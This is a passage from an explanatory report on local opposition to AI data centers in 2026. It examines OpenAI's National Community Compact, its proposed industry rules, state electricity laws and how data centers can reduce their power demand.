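TechSpot answers that the campaigns use true facts. This is slightly overstated, since not every data center raises bills. But a utility commission can check whether a particular project will, and the result does not depend on who posted the complaint.

### What the vote can and cannot show

Measures reach the ballot mostly where people have already organized, so 40 wins out of 41 do not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. In Joplin, Missouri, for example, opponents collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so there was no referendum, according to Ballotpedia's April list.

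Some places with strong opposition also ended up without a vote. In Mason, Michigan, residents submitted 700 signatures against a data center ordinance that they considered too weak, and the city council repealed the ordinance rather than hold a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.

Even so, the selection of towns probably does not explain most of the result. On November 3, 77% of voters opposed data centers, only slightly more than the roughly 70% in the Gallup poll, which was not limited to towns with a dispute. A general tendency to vote no does not explain the result either, because opponents had to vote yes on 27 of the 40 measures.

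The vote is much weaker evidence of which candidates people will support. Boulder City re-elected its mayor, Joe Hardy, with about 77% of the vote, although he had said he was open to a data center for the revenue. A council candidate who campaigned mainly against data centers finished third in a race for two seats. Nationally, members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose, according to a Newsweek analysis that Mollman (2026) cites in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. But Republicans supported data centers more strongly and lost heavily everywhere, so party alone could explain the pattern.

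### The first response from companies and investors

Stock prices fell sharply on Thursday, November 5. The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 5.5% and regained 1.09% the next day. Investors were reacting to the Democratic victories as well as the local measures, and the victories may have mattered more. Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centers, and a halt across Texas would affect far more construction than a ban in Conneaut. President Trump defended the building boom.

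McCauley listed four more local votes for December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota. The day after the election, officials in Hollis, Maine, lowered the size threshold in their proposed data center moratorium from 25,000 square feet to 2,500. Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on a ban with the same 25 MW limit as Conneaut's.

OpenAI published its National Community Compact on the day stocks fell. On Friday its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would press ahead with its US expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Friar said the midterms made her think about how to keep investing to meet customer demand. She added that OpenAI would "keep building out those relationships with communities" to get the computing power it needs.

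## The National Community Compact and what other companies promise

The National Community Compact of November 5 is OpenAI's main offer to the places where it wants to build. It contains promises about electricity costs, abandoned projects, water, noise, secrecy and jobs, and a commitment to write a separate local compact for each site. EconoTimes reports that the compact extends the Stargate Community promises OpenAI made in January and its later commitments in Georgia and Ohio.

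A resident could check some of the promises with a public document or a sound meter, but others don't have to be met until it is too late to change the project.

| Promise | What a resident could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for electricity and grid upgrades | The utility's contract and the state commission's file on it | Before the commission approves the contract |
| Financial assurances | The amount, the guarantor and the expiry date | Before major spending begins |
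| A water plan | The type of cooling and the expected use | Before the local board votes, if the plan is out by then |
| Published water and electricity use | OpenAI's figures against the utilities' records | After a year of operation |
| Construction plans | The plans against what the builders put up | Before and during construction |
| Noise studies | The forecast against readings at the property line | Once the site is running, then every year |
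| Limits on NDAs | Any agreement that a local official has signed | At any time, through a public records request |
| Jobs and training | The forecast against the yearly hiring figures | Every year |
| A local contact | Whether someone answers and fixes the problem | From the start of construction at the latest |
| Annual progress reports | Whether they cover every promise, including the missed ones | Every year |
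| A local compact | Its date against the date of the site plan's approval | Before the board votes |

### Electricity costs

OpenAI promises to pay the full cost of its electricity and of the infrastructure that delivers it. Deutscher gives new overhead power lines as an example. OpenAI would also cut its electricity use when demand is high, which the Grid Protectors Program covers.

The examples in OpenAI's January promises show that companies can pay their own way by quite different means. In Wisconsin, the utility WEC Energy Group proposed a dedicated electricity rate under which OpenAI's partners would pay for all the new power infrastructure. In Michigan, DTE Energy would supply the site from existing resources and a new battery that the project pays for. In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy plans to build enough generation and storage to supply most of the site's power.

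A dedicated rate is probably the easiest of these to check, because it keeps the cost of the new equipment separate, so a regulator can see whether the data center's payments cover it. If a utility uses existing plants, its actual spare capacity matters most. Suppose it has enough today but must build a new plant in five years because the data center used up the spare capacity. The data center helped cause that cost, but the utility may well spread it across all customers. In the invented example from the first section, households would pay the 4-cent price for five years and then move toward the 6-cent one.

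The contract between the utility and the data center should settle such questions, so a resident would need to read it before the state commission approves it. That can be difficult because utilities often ask regulators to keep the prices in these contracts confidential.

OpenAI's January and November promises also cover different costs. In January, OpenAI promised to pay its way on energy "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices", which concerns other people's bills. The November promise, as EconoTimes describes it, concerns OpenAI's own costs. Modeling of Texas by Zhou and colleagues suggests that a data center can push up wholesale prices while paying every bill it receives. OpenAI could therefore keep the November promise and break the January one, though Deutscher treats them as the same commitment.

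A resident could not detect this from an electricity bill. Detecting it would require modeling the regional market with and without the data center, and the utility or the commission would have to pay for that work.

### If OpenAI delays, shrinks or cancels a project

For ratepayers, the financial assurances may be the most valuable part of the compact. OpenAI promises to provide them before major spending begins, to protect other electricity customers if a project is late, smaller than planned or canceled. Such an assurance is usually a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a parent company, and the utility can draw on it if the customer stops paying.

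How much a guarantee protects other customers depends on its size. In the invented example, the new plant costs $500 million a year for 20 years, or $10 billion in total. If the data center never opens and the utility holds a guarantee worth three years of payments, the utility can collect $1.5 billion. The other customers could still owe as much as $8.5 billion, less whatever the utility earns by selling the plant's power to someone else. A guarantee for the full amount would leave them owing nothing but would be expensive for OpenAI, so the utility and the company have reason to bargain over the size.

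The guarantee's value also depends on who backs it. OpenAI would be most likely to cancel several projects at once if its revenue fell far short of its plans, which is also when its own guarantee would be worth least. A bank's letter of credit would still be good, but a guarantee from a subsidiary that owns only a half-finished building would be nearly worthless.

### Water, noise and construction plans

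OpenAI promises to draw up a water plan for each site, favor cooling systems that need little water, and publish how much water and electricity each site uses. It already favored such systems in January, when it cited Abilene's mayor, Weldon Hurt, as saying that the site there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. If that is right, the site adds about 0.14% to the city's annual water use, a small increase even for a dry part of Texas.

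A preference still allows OpenAI to choose a system that uses more water at another site. Evaporative cooling uses more water but often less electricity, so a company may prefer it where water is cheap. The water plan should show which system OpenAI has chosen, and residents would need to see it before their local board votes. The published figures come later and would be more useful by month than by year, because evaporative cooling needs most of its water in hot weather, when a town is also most likely to run short of water.

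Press accounts differ on when OpenAI promises to publish construction plans and noise information. Deutscher reports that OpenAI will publish the plans and noise projections before construction begins. EconoTimes reports that it will publish the plans and independent noise studies before operations begin, and annually afterward. Construction and operations can begin years apart. Deutscher's timing makes more sense for the plans, which are of little use once the building is finished. Both accounts could be right about noise. Before construction, an engineer can only estimate the sound from the equipment's specifications and the distance to the nearest houses. Real measurements have to wait until the fans are running. Residents need the estimate to argue about the layout, and the measurements to check the estimate.

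Sataua writes that OpenAI would commission the noise studies, so "independent" here means done by an outside firm that OpenAI chooses and pays. This arrangement is common and doesn't make the results wrong, but a county could ask to choose the firm itself, and neighbors can take their own noise readings at night. OpenAI also promised to tell residents how its plans could affect traffic and lighting, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), which summarized a Reuters report.

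### What OpenAI promised about NDAs

Reporters disagree about whether OpenAI is giving up NDAs. Deutscher writes that it pledged not to use them, and Ifeng similarly reports that it will no longer use them with public officials in talks about future sites. EconoTimes says OpenAI promised to "avoid" them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026) reports that the company will "largely" stop signing them. According to Sataua, however, OpenAI promised only not to require public officials to sign one as a condition of discussions or negotiations.

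Sataua's version is a weaker promise because OpenAI could still offer an official an NDA, and the official could sign it. A county manager who gets a call from a company with $20 billion to spend may not feel free to refuse, even if OpenAI would have kept talking without an NDA.

It is probably also the most accurate version. A reporter in a hurry could easily leave out a legal qualification like "as a condition of discussions or negotiations", and it is hard to see why Sataua would have added it. Until OpenAI has negotiated a few sites under the compact, residents would be wise to assume that it may still ask for NDAs.

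The exceptions matter under either reading. As Deutscher quotes them, OpenAI may still ask for "narrow protections" for security details, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". The security exception is easy to defend, since the public doesn't need to know where the cameras are. "Competitively sensitive" is much broader. It could cover how much power OpenAI has secured, what it pays and when a site will open, which ratepayers and neighbors want to know as well as rivals.

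Early in a project, the most sensitive fact may be that OpenAI is the buyer, because landowners can ask for a higher price once they know. If OpenAI treats its name as competitively sensitive, officials could know for months that the company is coming while residents do not. A sensible compromise would be to keep the name secret until the company has an option on the land and to publish it well before any vote.

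In Harwood, North Dakota, the mayor signed an NDA, and residents complained that they learned about the data center very late. Neither OpenAI's promise nor a real ban on NDAs by OpenAI would have applied, because Applied Digital was building the site for Oracle. If they had applied, a ban would have let the mayor tell residents much sooner, while the promise as Sataua describes it would have let the mayor refuse to sign and keep talking to the company. Neither would cover a case where a developer found a site, signed an NDA with the county and later leased the finished buildings to OpenAI.

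Residents can use the state's public records law to request any confidentiality agreement from the county. Many counties leave the early talks to an economic development agency, so residents may want to send the agency the same request.

### Jobs, reports and the local compact

OpenAI promises to publish the number of jobs it expects at each site, to work with unions and training providers, and to report every year on hiring and apprenticeships. The reports could eventually show whether hardware upgrades create lasting work, as OpenAI argues. According to Ifeng, Lehane told reporters that the hardware needs replacing every three to five years, so the first good evidence from any new site would come that long after it opens. The reports would need to separate permanent staff from contractors and local people from traveling crews. They should also include pay, because job counts alone could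 not confirm Lehane's figure of $80,000 for the average salary of the permanent jobs in Pike County.

The promise of a local contact is modest but useful to residents disturbed by, for example, trucks at five in the morning. EconoTimes describes a contact for the whole life of the site. Deutscher writes that OpenAI will name one once construction is underway, which would be too late for residents to ask whether the site should be built at all.

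The local compact could matter most, because OpenAI promises to involve residents while its plans can still change. Plans become much harder to change once a county board has approved them, so a compact should be finished before that vote. OpenAI's record from before November is mixed. In August it announced the Pike County lease, then promised to keep meeting residents to shape an Ohio Community Compact that would turn general principles into "specific, public measures". In Georgia, too, it announced the site before there was a compact. It would be unfair to hold those projects to a promise OpenAI had not yet made, but they show the order in which it has worked so far.

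OpenAI also promises sustained investment in priorities that it chooses with residents, such as the free school meals it is funding in Effingham County. Residents can help decide how OpenAI builds, but they do not get a veto. In a town with no referendum, the local board still decides whether the project goes ahead.

### Sites that the compact leaves out

The compact covers future sites that OpenAI "owns and operates", but few of the sites OpenAI has announced fit that description. According to Ifeng's summary of the Reuters report, partners such as Oracle are building and own a large part of OpenAI's data center infrastructure, with the capacity reserved for OpenAI.

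The compact's biggest omission is leased sites. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reports that OpenAI will only be SB Energy's customer in Pike County, so the national compact does not apply, although OpenAI has made separate promises there. The compact also leaves out sites where OpenAI buys computing from a cloud company, as it does from Oracle in Abilene, and sites that a developer builds for Oracle and OpenAI together, as in Saline Township, Michigan. People in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, must rely mainly on Microsoft's promises. Those promises apply to the sites Microsoft builds for OpenAI, according to OpenAI's January page.

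Effingham County is the most likely site to qualify, because OpenAI is developing it directly. But when OpenAI announced the project in July, it had not settled the financing or the operating model. If an investor owned the buildings and leased them to OpenAI, or if OpenAI hired another company to run them, the site might no longer be one that OpenAI "owns and operates." Neither arrangement would be unusual for a $20 billion project. A county could guard against this by asking that the local compact bind any later owner or operator.

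There is a reasonable case for the limit, since OpenAI cannot promise what another company will do with its own building, and making promises it had no power to keep would be worse. But OpenAI is often the main customer, so it could refuse to lease any site whose developer had not accepted the same terms. Offering a 20-year lease would give it strong leverage.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks a promise

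Press accounts of the compact mention no penalty for a broken promise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI argued that voluntary company commitments need the support of federal, state and local rules, and so it published proposals for new laws alongside the compact.

A promise on a company's website is not usually a contract. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and residents have given OpenAI nothing in return for the compact. A resident might argue in court that they relied on a promise and suffered for it, but that case would be hard to win if the dispute were about a noise study or a late annual report.

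Some of the promises can still become binding through other documents. If the financial assurances are in the utility's contract, the utility can collect on them. A county can write water limits, noise limits and the local compact into a development agreement or, where state law allows, into the conditions for approving the site plan. The county has the most leverage before it approves anything. Once it has approved the site plan and construction has begun, it has much less to offer OpenAI in return for new terms.

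The promises about NDAs and annual reports are harder to enforce. If OpenAI asked a mayor to sign an NDA next spring, the likely consequence would be bad publicity. That would matter to a company that wants to build in many more places, because opponents in the next county would repeat the story. But it would matter less once OpenAI had all the sites it needed, and the data centers will run for decades after that.

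OpenAI would produce the annual progress reports itself. In Georgia, it also plans to publish annual independent audits, according to Data Centre Magazine. Their value will depend on whether the auditor can check evidence such as water meters and hiring records, or only confirm that OpenAI published its reports. Residents could ask for the auditor's instructions and full findings to be made public.

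### What changed between January and November

The Stargate Community promises were broader than the compact in one way and much thinner in most others.

| Subject | Stargate Community, January | National Community Compact, November |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Every Stargate site, including those with partners | Future sites that OpenAI owns and operates |
| Electricity | Pay its own way so that local prices do not rise | Pay the full cost of its electricity and infrastructure |
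| Delayed or canceled projects | No promise | Financial assurances |
| Water | Priority for closed-loop or low-water cooling | The same, with a plan and published use for each site |
| Noise | No promise | Independent studies |
| NDAs | No promise | Limits on their use with public officials |
| Jobs | Training through "OpenAI Academies" | Published forecasts and annual hiring reports |
| Local document | A Stargate Community plan | A local compact |

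Most of the additions give residents something they can look up. In January, OpenAI mainly described intentions and gave examples from its partners' projects, such as at least $175 million that partners would spend on local infrastructure and water restoration in Wisconsin. Residents of Port Washington, one of the Wisconsin sites, could not have learned from the January page how loud the data center would be or what would happen to electricity bills if the project failed. In April, voters there backed the city's new referendum rule by about two to one. They may have had many reasons, but the January promises clearly had not reassured most of them.

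OpenAI says it was working on the new pledges before the November vote, as Moon reported, and Ifeng's summary dates the work to August. OpenAI's earlier local promises make this believable. In an August 7 letter about its Texas plans, OpenAI (2026) promised the state and local communities accurate and timely information on electricity and water use, infrastructure investments and public incentives. Ten days later it promised yearly reports in Pike County on hiring, community investment, water and energy. It had also planned the independent audits in Georgia by the summer. The compact looks like a collection of these local promises with the sections on NDAs and financial assurances added.

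OpenAI nevertheless presented the compact as an answer to the vote. In the LinkedIn post of November 5, Lehane wrote that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". Both accounts can be true if the company had a draft ready and timed its release to follow the vote. But a compact that OpenAI began in August could not have drawn much on the November results, and it only partly fits them. It offers much of what the Harwood measure would have required, such as more public information and an independent review of some of the technical claims, but nothing for the places that voted for bans or for towns like Janesville that wanted the final say.

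OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a different approach the day after the election, saying the company needed to explain better to local communities why data centers are good for them, according to Ifeng. Better explanations would address a misunderstanding of the benefits, but they would do less for residents who understand the project well and want a written guarantee.

### Promises by other companies

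Microsoft promised to pay for its own electricity in January, and OpenAI did the same later that month. The Energy Mag reports that Microsoft presented its promise as a response to growing political and local resistance, and warned that AI could keep growing only by avoiding fights over energy and water. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, followed in February. In March, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

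| Who | When in 2026 | Promise on power costs | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | January | Not to shift energy costs to residents | Its data centers, including those it builds for OpenAI |
| OpenAI | January | To pay its own way so that local prices do not rise | Every Stargate site |
| Anthropic | February | To cover electricity costs and grid upgrades | Its data centers |
| Seven technology companies, with the White House | March | To protect ratepayers | The signers' data centers |
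| Google | November 5 | To pay all electricity costs and finance related grid upgrades | A $17 billion project in Wyoming |
| OpenAI | November 5 | To pay all electricity and infrastructure costs | Future sites it owns and operates |

Google's promise is the narrowest and probably the easiest to check, because it concerns one project and Wyoming residents know which contract to ask about. Anthropic's may be the most ambitious. The web address of its announcement contains the words "covering electricity price increases", and covering other customers' increases would go further than paying for the company's own lines and power. If Anthropic includes increases that come through the wholesale market, its promise would address the problem that OpenAI's November promise seems to leave open. Someone would still have to estimate how much a particular data center had raised prices, and the company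 and its neighbors might disagree about the estimate.

Companies can agree on power costs because opponents often mention bills and some states were already moving to protect ratepayers from the cost of serving large users. A company that expects regulators to make it pay anyway gives up little by promising to pay. The promises are therefore weaker evidence of goodwill than they might appear, though households still benefit if they avoid higher bills.

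A joint pledge has an advantage over separate ones. If one company pays for all its grid upgrades while a rival gets other customers to share the cost, the first company is at a disadvantage and may be tempted to look for a cheaper deal at its next site. A pledge that all the large builders keep would remove much of that temptation. It would not cover smaller developers that did not sign it, some of which build sites that the large companies later lease. The White House also does not approve household electricity prices, so ratepayers in a state like Georgia still depend on what the state commission writes into each contract.

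## The laws OpenAI proposes

On November 5, 2026, alongside its compact, OpenAI published the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a set of proposed rules for the whole industry. According to EconoTimes, the aim is to protect residents regardless of who builds near them. That would fill the compact's largest gap, since a law could apply to developers that no company's pledge covers. The compact doesn't cover the site in Saline Township, Michigan, for example, but a state law could bind whichever company signs the utility's contract. It would probably come too late for Saline Township, since new rules seldom change signed contracts, but it could help the next town in that position.

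### What OpenAI asks of each level of government

OpenAI wants state utility commissions to require financial assurances from large electricity customers. It wants Congress to speed up transmission upgrades and to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity. More than one level of government could enact most of its other proposals.

| Subject | What OpenAI proposes | Who could enact it |
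|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | Developers cover their own costs and provide financial assurances | State legislatures and utility commissions |
| Power cuts | Incentives, such as easier grid connections, for sites that can cut their use | FERC, grid operators and states |
| NDAs | Limits on their use with public officials | State legislatures, or a county for its own staff |
| Reporting | Public figures on water, energy, noise and hiring | State legislatures, or local boards as a condition of approval |
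| Tax incentives | Public terms, measurable commitments and ways to recover the money | Whichever government grants the incentive |
| Jobs and suppliers | Early purchasing plans for local suppliers, and hiring forecasts used to train residents | States and local governments |
| Grid and clean power | Faster transmission upgrades and more tax incentives | Congress |

A county could adopt some of these measures without waiting for its state. It could tell its staff not to sign NDAs, and could refuse a tax break to any developer that won't publish the terms.

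The blueprint seems to offer local boards and voters little new power. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that host communities should have "a clear say", but neither EconoTimes nor Deutscher reports any proposal for a referendum or a local veto. Two days before the blueprint came out, voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves a veto over large projects at one site.

The requests to Congress would help OpenAI most directly. Congress cut the tax credits for wind and solar power in July 2025, and restoring them would use public money to lower the cost of the electricity that data centers need. Other customers could also gain, because more power plants and lines would hold down wholesale prices.

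### What would stay voluntary

If lawmakers adopted the blueprint, every large developer would have to pay for its electricity, guarantee the utility against a canceled project, limit its use of NDAs and publish yearly figures. OpenAI has already promised to do all this at future sites it owns and operates.

Other parts of the compact would apparently remain promises by OpenAI alone. The summaries by Deutscher and EconoTimes include no legal requirement to write a local compact, name a local contact, choose low-water cooling or invest in residents' priorities. A developer could install evaporative cooling in a desert town and comply with the law by publishing how much water it used. It would likewise have to report its noise level but not limit it.

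There are decent reasons to leave some of this out. Low-water cooling often takes more electricity, so a rule that suits Nevada might waste electricity beside Lake Michigan. A developer required to write a local compact might also submit a standard document as a formality. But a state could avoid both problems by letting each county set its own water and noise limits, with a minimum standard for counties that have no engineers to advise them.

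### Electricity costs in Texas, Ohio and Oregon

Several states had rules for large power users well before OpenAI proposed any.

| Law or action | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Connection rules and emergency power cuts for users of 75 MW or more | Signed in June 2025 |
| Ohio regulators' order for the utility AEP Ohio | Minimum payments by data centers above 25 MW | Issued in July 2025 |
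| Oregon's POWER Act | Separate rates and long contracts for users above 20 MW | Signed in June 2025 |
| FERC's action on large power users | Grid operators must justify or reform their connection procedures | Under way in early November 2026 |
| Senate permitting bill | States could require power limits as a condition of service | Pending in early November 2026 |
| Maine's moratorium bill | A halt to large data centers until November 2027 | Vetoed in April 2026 |
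| Texas moratorium | An immediate halt to new data centers | A campaign promise by the governor-elect |

The Texas law, Senate Bill 6, deals partly with speculative requests for power. A developer may ask several utilities to supply the same data center and build wherever it gets the best offer. If each utility treats the request as firm, the state plans for several data centers when only one will be built. The law requires a large user to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that it controls the land, and disclose similar requests it has made elsewhere.

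Ohio's rule is closer to the financial assurances in the blueprint. For up to 12 years, a new data center served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. A developer that reserves 1,000 MW but uses only 400 MW still pays for 850 MW, so most of the cost of the idle lines doesn't fall on other customers. The developer also has to show that it can afford the payments, and it owes a fee if it cancels.

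Requests for power from data centers in AEP Ohio's territory fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the order, before anyone had paid a bill under it. Some of the lost requests may have been for real projects that moved to another state, but developers probably made many of them only because requests were cheap.

Oregon's law requires regulators to put users of more than 20 MW in their own class and to charge that class for the costs it causes. Those users must also sign contracts of at least 10 years. The law covers investor-owned utilities but not public or cooperative ones, some of which serve large data centers.

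OpenAI's cost proposals are not especially demanding compared with these rules. They would change little in Ohio but more in a state with no rules for large users. How much more would depend on details that lawmakers or regulators would have to decide, especially the size of the guarantee and who must back it.

None of the three states' rules fully solves the problem of wholesale prices. AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own the plants that generate it, so the 85% minimum protects people from paying for unused lines but not from higher market prices for electricity.

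### Paying for flexibility or requiring it

OpenAI promises to cut its own power use when the grid is strained, and it proposes incentives for the whole industry to do the same. According to EconoTimes, sites that can safely use less power when it is scarce would get easier grid connections. Deutscher also describes incentives for AI companies to use less at peak times.

An easier connection could save a developer years of waiting for new lines and plants. If a utility can count on a 1,000 MW site dropping to 600 MW when demand peaks, it needs only 600 MW of spare capacity for those hours and may be able to connect the site much sooner. In exchange, the developer gives up some computing on a few days a year. Sites that can't cut back safely would wait their turn.

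Texas goes further by requiring large users that connect after the end of 2025 to let the utility cut their power in the rare emergency when it would otherwise have to black out other customers. Texas can also pay large users to reduce demand before a shortage becomes that severe. A state that adopted only OpenAI's incentives could not force a data center that had turned them down to accept emergency cuts.

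Texas's experience also suggests how an incentive can go wrong. The state has traditionally charged large users for transmission according to how much power they draw during four 15-minute peaks, one each month from June to September. A data center that guesses those times correctly and switches off can avoid most of the charge for the year. The lines still cost the same, so other customers pay more. Senate Bill 6 required the state's utility commission to review this method. Any state that rewards flexibility would need to check that the reward is no larger than the saving to the grid.

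At the federal level, FERC was already moving toward what OpenAI proposes. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the agency to consider standard rules for connecting users above 20 MW, including faster treatment for those that agree to power cuts. By the following November, FERC had told grid operators to justify or reform their procedures, and Geman reported that its demand includes provisions to promote flexible data centers. This would matter most in states like Ohio and Michigan, which belong to regional grids under FERC's oversight. Most of Texas is on a separate grid largely outside FERC's control, and Georgia has no regional grid operator, so Effingham County depends much more on the state commission.

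The Senate's permitting bill would explicitly allow states to require data centers to limit their power use at times as a condition of receiving grid service. States regulate retail electricity sales and FERC regulates interstate transmission, but a very large data center may connect directly to a transmission line, so a developer could argue in court that a state's conditions intrude on federal authority. The bill's explicit permission would make that argument much harder to win.

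The bill would also let a state use compulsion where OpenAI proposes incentives. It was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. Deutscher writes that the Democrats campaigned for curbs on data center construction, so a new version might well be stricter.

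### NDAs, tax breaks and public reports

Under existing state public records laws, an agency generally can't withhold a document just because it promised a company it would. But many of these laws exempt trade secrets, and some keep talks about a new business confidential until the deal is done, though that is often the period residents care about.

OpenAI proposes limits for the industry similar to those it accepted for itself. If a statute copied OpenAI's promise as Sataua describes it, officials could still agree to sign agreements. A legislature that wanted stricter limits could forbid officials to sign them or declare them void. Either rule would have applied in Harwood, North Dakota, which OpenAI's compact would not have covered.

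The exception for "competitively sensitive" information would be a bigger problem in a law than in OpenAI's promise, because every developer could use it. Lawmakers could limit the problem by listing facts that developers can never keep secret once a project needs public approval, including the developer's name, the power and water it expects to use, and any tax break it has requested.

A county treasurer may find the proposals on tax incentives the most useful part of the blueprint. OpenAI suggests that governments publish the terms, attach measurable commitments, and be able to recover the benefits if a developer falls short. Many incentive agreements already include such recovery terms, called clawbacks. Suppose a county gives up $100 million in taxes in return for 1,000 permanent jobs, and only 600 appear. A proportional clawback would return $40 million. The county would first have to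 settle whether contractors count as jobs and how long a job must last, because the two sides will disagree about both once $40 million is at stake.

### Moratorium bills

OpenAI's proposals assume that construction will go on. Some state politicians want it to stop for a while.

Maine came closest to a statewide halt on large data centers. In April 2026, its legislature passed a bill to halt those of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project planned for a former paper mill in Jay. In November, voters in three places in Maine approved local six-month moratoriums.

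In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, campaigned for an immediate moratorium. She can't impose a lasting one by order alone. The legislature wrote the state's electricity law and would probably have to pass a statewide halt. Many Texans also have a reason to oppose a halt because of the large amount of construction already under way. But as governor she will appoint utility commissioners and can veto bills, so developers may accept stricter rules to avoid a fight with her.

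A moratorium can give a state time to write rules on cost and water before developers sign contracts that those rules can't change. This is also the best answer to Lehane's warning that a pause would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Lawmakers would have less need for a pause if they had good rules ready, including some of the ones OpenAI suggests.

### Should OpenAI be writing the rules?

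OpenAI makes a strong but limited case for common rules. A law, like a joint pledge, would keep rivals from undercutting a company that pays all its costs. It would also bind developers too small or obscure to worry about bad publicity.

State laws would still leave some competition between states for investment, because a developer that dislikes Ohio's minimum payments can look at another state. A national rule would do more to stop this, but OpenAI's requests to Congress, as reported by EconoTimes, concern transmission and tax incentives. That would leave cost protection mainly to the states.

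Google and Anthropic have made promises on electricity costs similar to OpenAI's, as Deutscher notes, so a law with the same terms would require little more of them. It would affect smaller developers most, because a guarantee of $1 billion or more is a serious obstacle for a firm with one site and no large backer. As a side effect, this would favor the largest companies, but it can also be good for ratepayers, since such a small firm is more likely to fail and leave an unused power line behind.

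Critics have a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI in particular, because it favors regulation in general terms but resists it when a legislature is about to pass some, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial*. The article compares an earlier OpenAI policy paper with SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The bill would have required outside audits and incident reports, and OpenAI's paper, which came after the bill, also proposed auditing. Yet OpenAI had opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did in 2024.

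The comparison isn't conclusive. OpenAI said at the time that rules on AI models should come from the federal government, and a company can consistently support an idea in one form and oppose it in another. Data center rules are also a different subject, and OpenAI is now inviting states to act on them. Sataua's skeptics criticized the new name rather than the proposed laws.

OpenAI's earlier proposals also support the suspicion. In 2024, Lehane presented an infrastructure blueprint at CSIS, the Washington think tank. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI Economic Zones for data center permitting* reports that the blueprint's first suggestion was to create zones where states would encourage faster permits and approvals for data centers and power plants. In return, communities would get a share of the computing. Two years later, after many local fights, OpenAI was proposing limits on developers.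 It had probably both learned from the people it met in Georgia and Ohio and concluded that some regulation was coming and that it would rather help write it.

Neither motive makes a rule bad. Ohio's regulators adopted their minimum payments after large technology companies backed looser terms, and OpenAI now recommends broadly similar protections. A legislator could adopt the blueprint's proposals and add a compulsory power cut or a water limit. OpenAI's response to such a bill would be much better evidence of its intentions than the blueprint is.

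It is unclear whether any legislator had taken up the blueprint by early December 2026. Deutscher and EconoTimes name no sponsor or bill in their accounts of its release, and most state legislatures were not due to meet until January.

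## The Grid Protectors Program

A data center can promise to use less power through a contract with its utility, without a new law. OpenAI already had such a contract in Georgia when it launched the Grid Protectors Program on November 2, 2026.

The program covers future sites that OpenAI develops itself. So far, only the Effingham County site has an agreed figure. OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power, the local utility, includes up to 1,000 MW of demand response, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). OpenAI compares this to the average demand of more households than there are in Washington, D.C., and Boston combined. But Georgia Power is likely to need the reduction on hot afternoons, when an air-conditioned house can easily draw twice its average, so 1,000 MW would then supply far fewer homes.

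Outside Georgia, the program is still a goal. OpenAI says it will "develop arrangements" with utilities, regulators and policymakers. Geman reported that OpenAI and the utility would have to agree for each site on how much power to cut, how quickly and for how long, and that OpenAI will announce the details as it settles them. Even in Georgia, the figure is "up to 1,000 MW," and neither Geman nor Newsroom America gives a minimum, a notice period or a penalty.

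OpenAI acknowledges that flexibility cannot replace new power plants and lines. The Effingham County site would draw 3,200 MW at full load. If OpenAI cut the full 1,000 MW at the worst moment of the year, Georgia Power would still have to supply 2,200 MW.

### How an AI data center cuts its power use

If Georgia Power expected demand to peak at 5 p.m. on a hot day and asked OpenAI that morning to cut its power use, OpenAI could combine several methods.

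| Method | How quickly it works | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying non-urgent jobs | At once, for jobs not yet started | Until the results are due | Late results |
| Pausing training runs | Minutes | Hours or days | Idle chips and a later model |
| Capping chip power | Seconds | As long as needed | Slower work |
| Moving user requests to other sites | Minutes | While the other sites have room | Spare servers elsewhere |
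| Batteries | Less than a second | Often about four hours | The batteries themselves |
| Backup generators | Seconds to minutes | Until the fuel or the permitted hours run out | Fuel and air pollution |

The easiest jobs to delay are those that nobody is waiting for. If a customer sends a million documents to process by the next day, OpenAI can hold that work until the evening peak has passed.

Pausing a training run takes more care. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model over days or weeks, and the software regularly saves them in a file called a checkpoint. To pause, the software saves a new checkpoint and stops the chips, and later it loads the file and continues from the same point. If the chips stop before the software can save, the work since the last checkpoint is lost.

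Capping a chip's power makes it slow down and run at a lower voltage. Its computing circuits use power roughly in proportion to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If both fall by 10%, power falls to about 73% of its old level (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while the chip still works at 90% of its old speed. Real savings are smaller because some parts of a server draw power whatever the clock speed. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) found that light caps slowed AI jobs only modestly but tighter ones slowed them much more.

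OpenAI can't delay a ChatGPT answer until midnight, but it can send the question to a data center in another region, which adds only a fraction of a second. The other site needs idle servers and a grid with power to spare, so a second site in Alabama would be little help during a heat wave across the whole Southeast.

With all of these methods, the cooling system also has less heat to remove, so its power use falls too.

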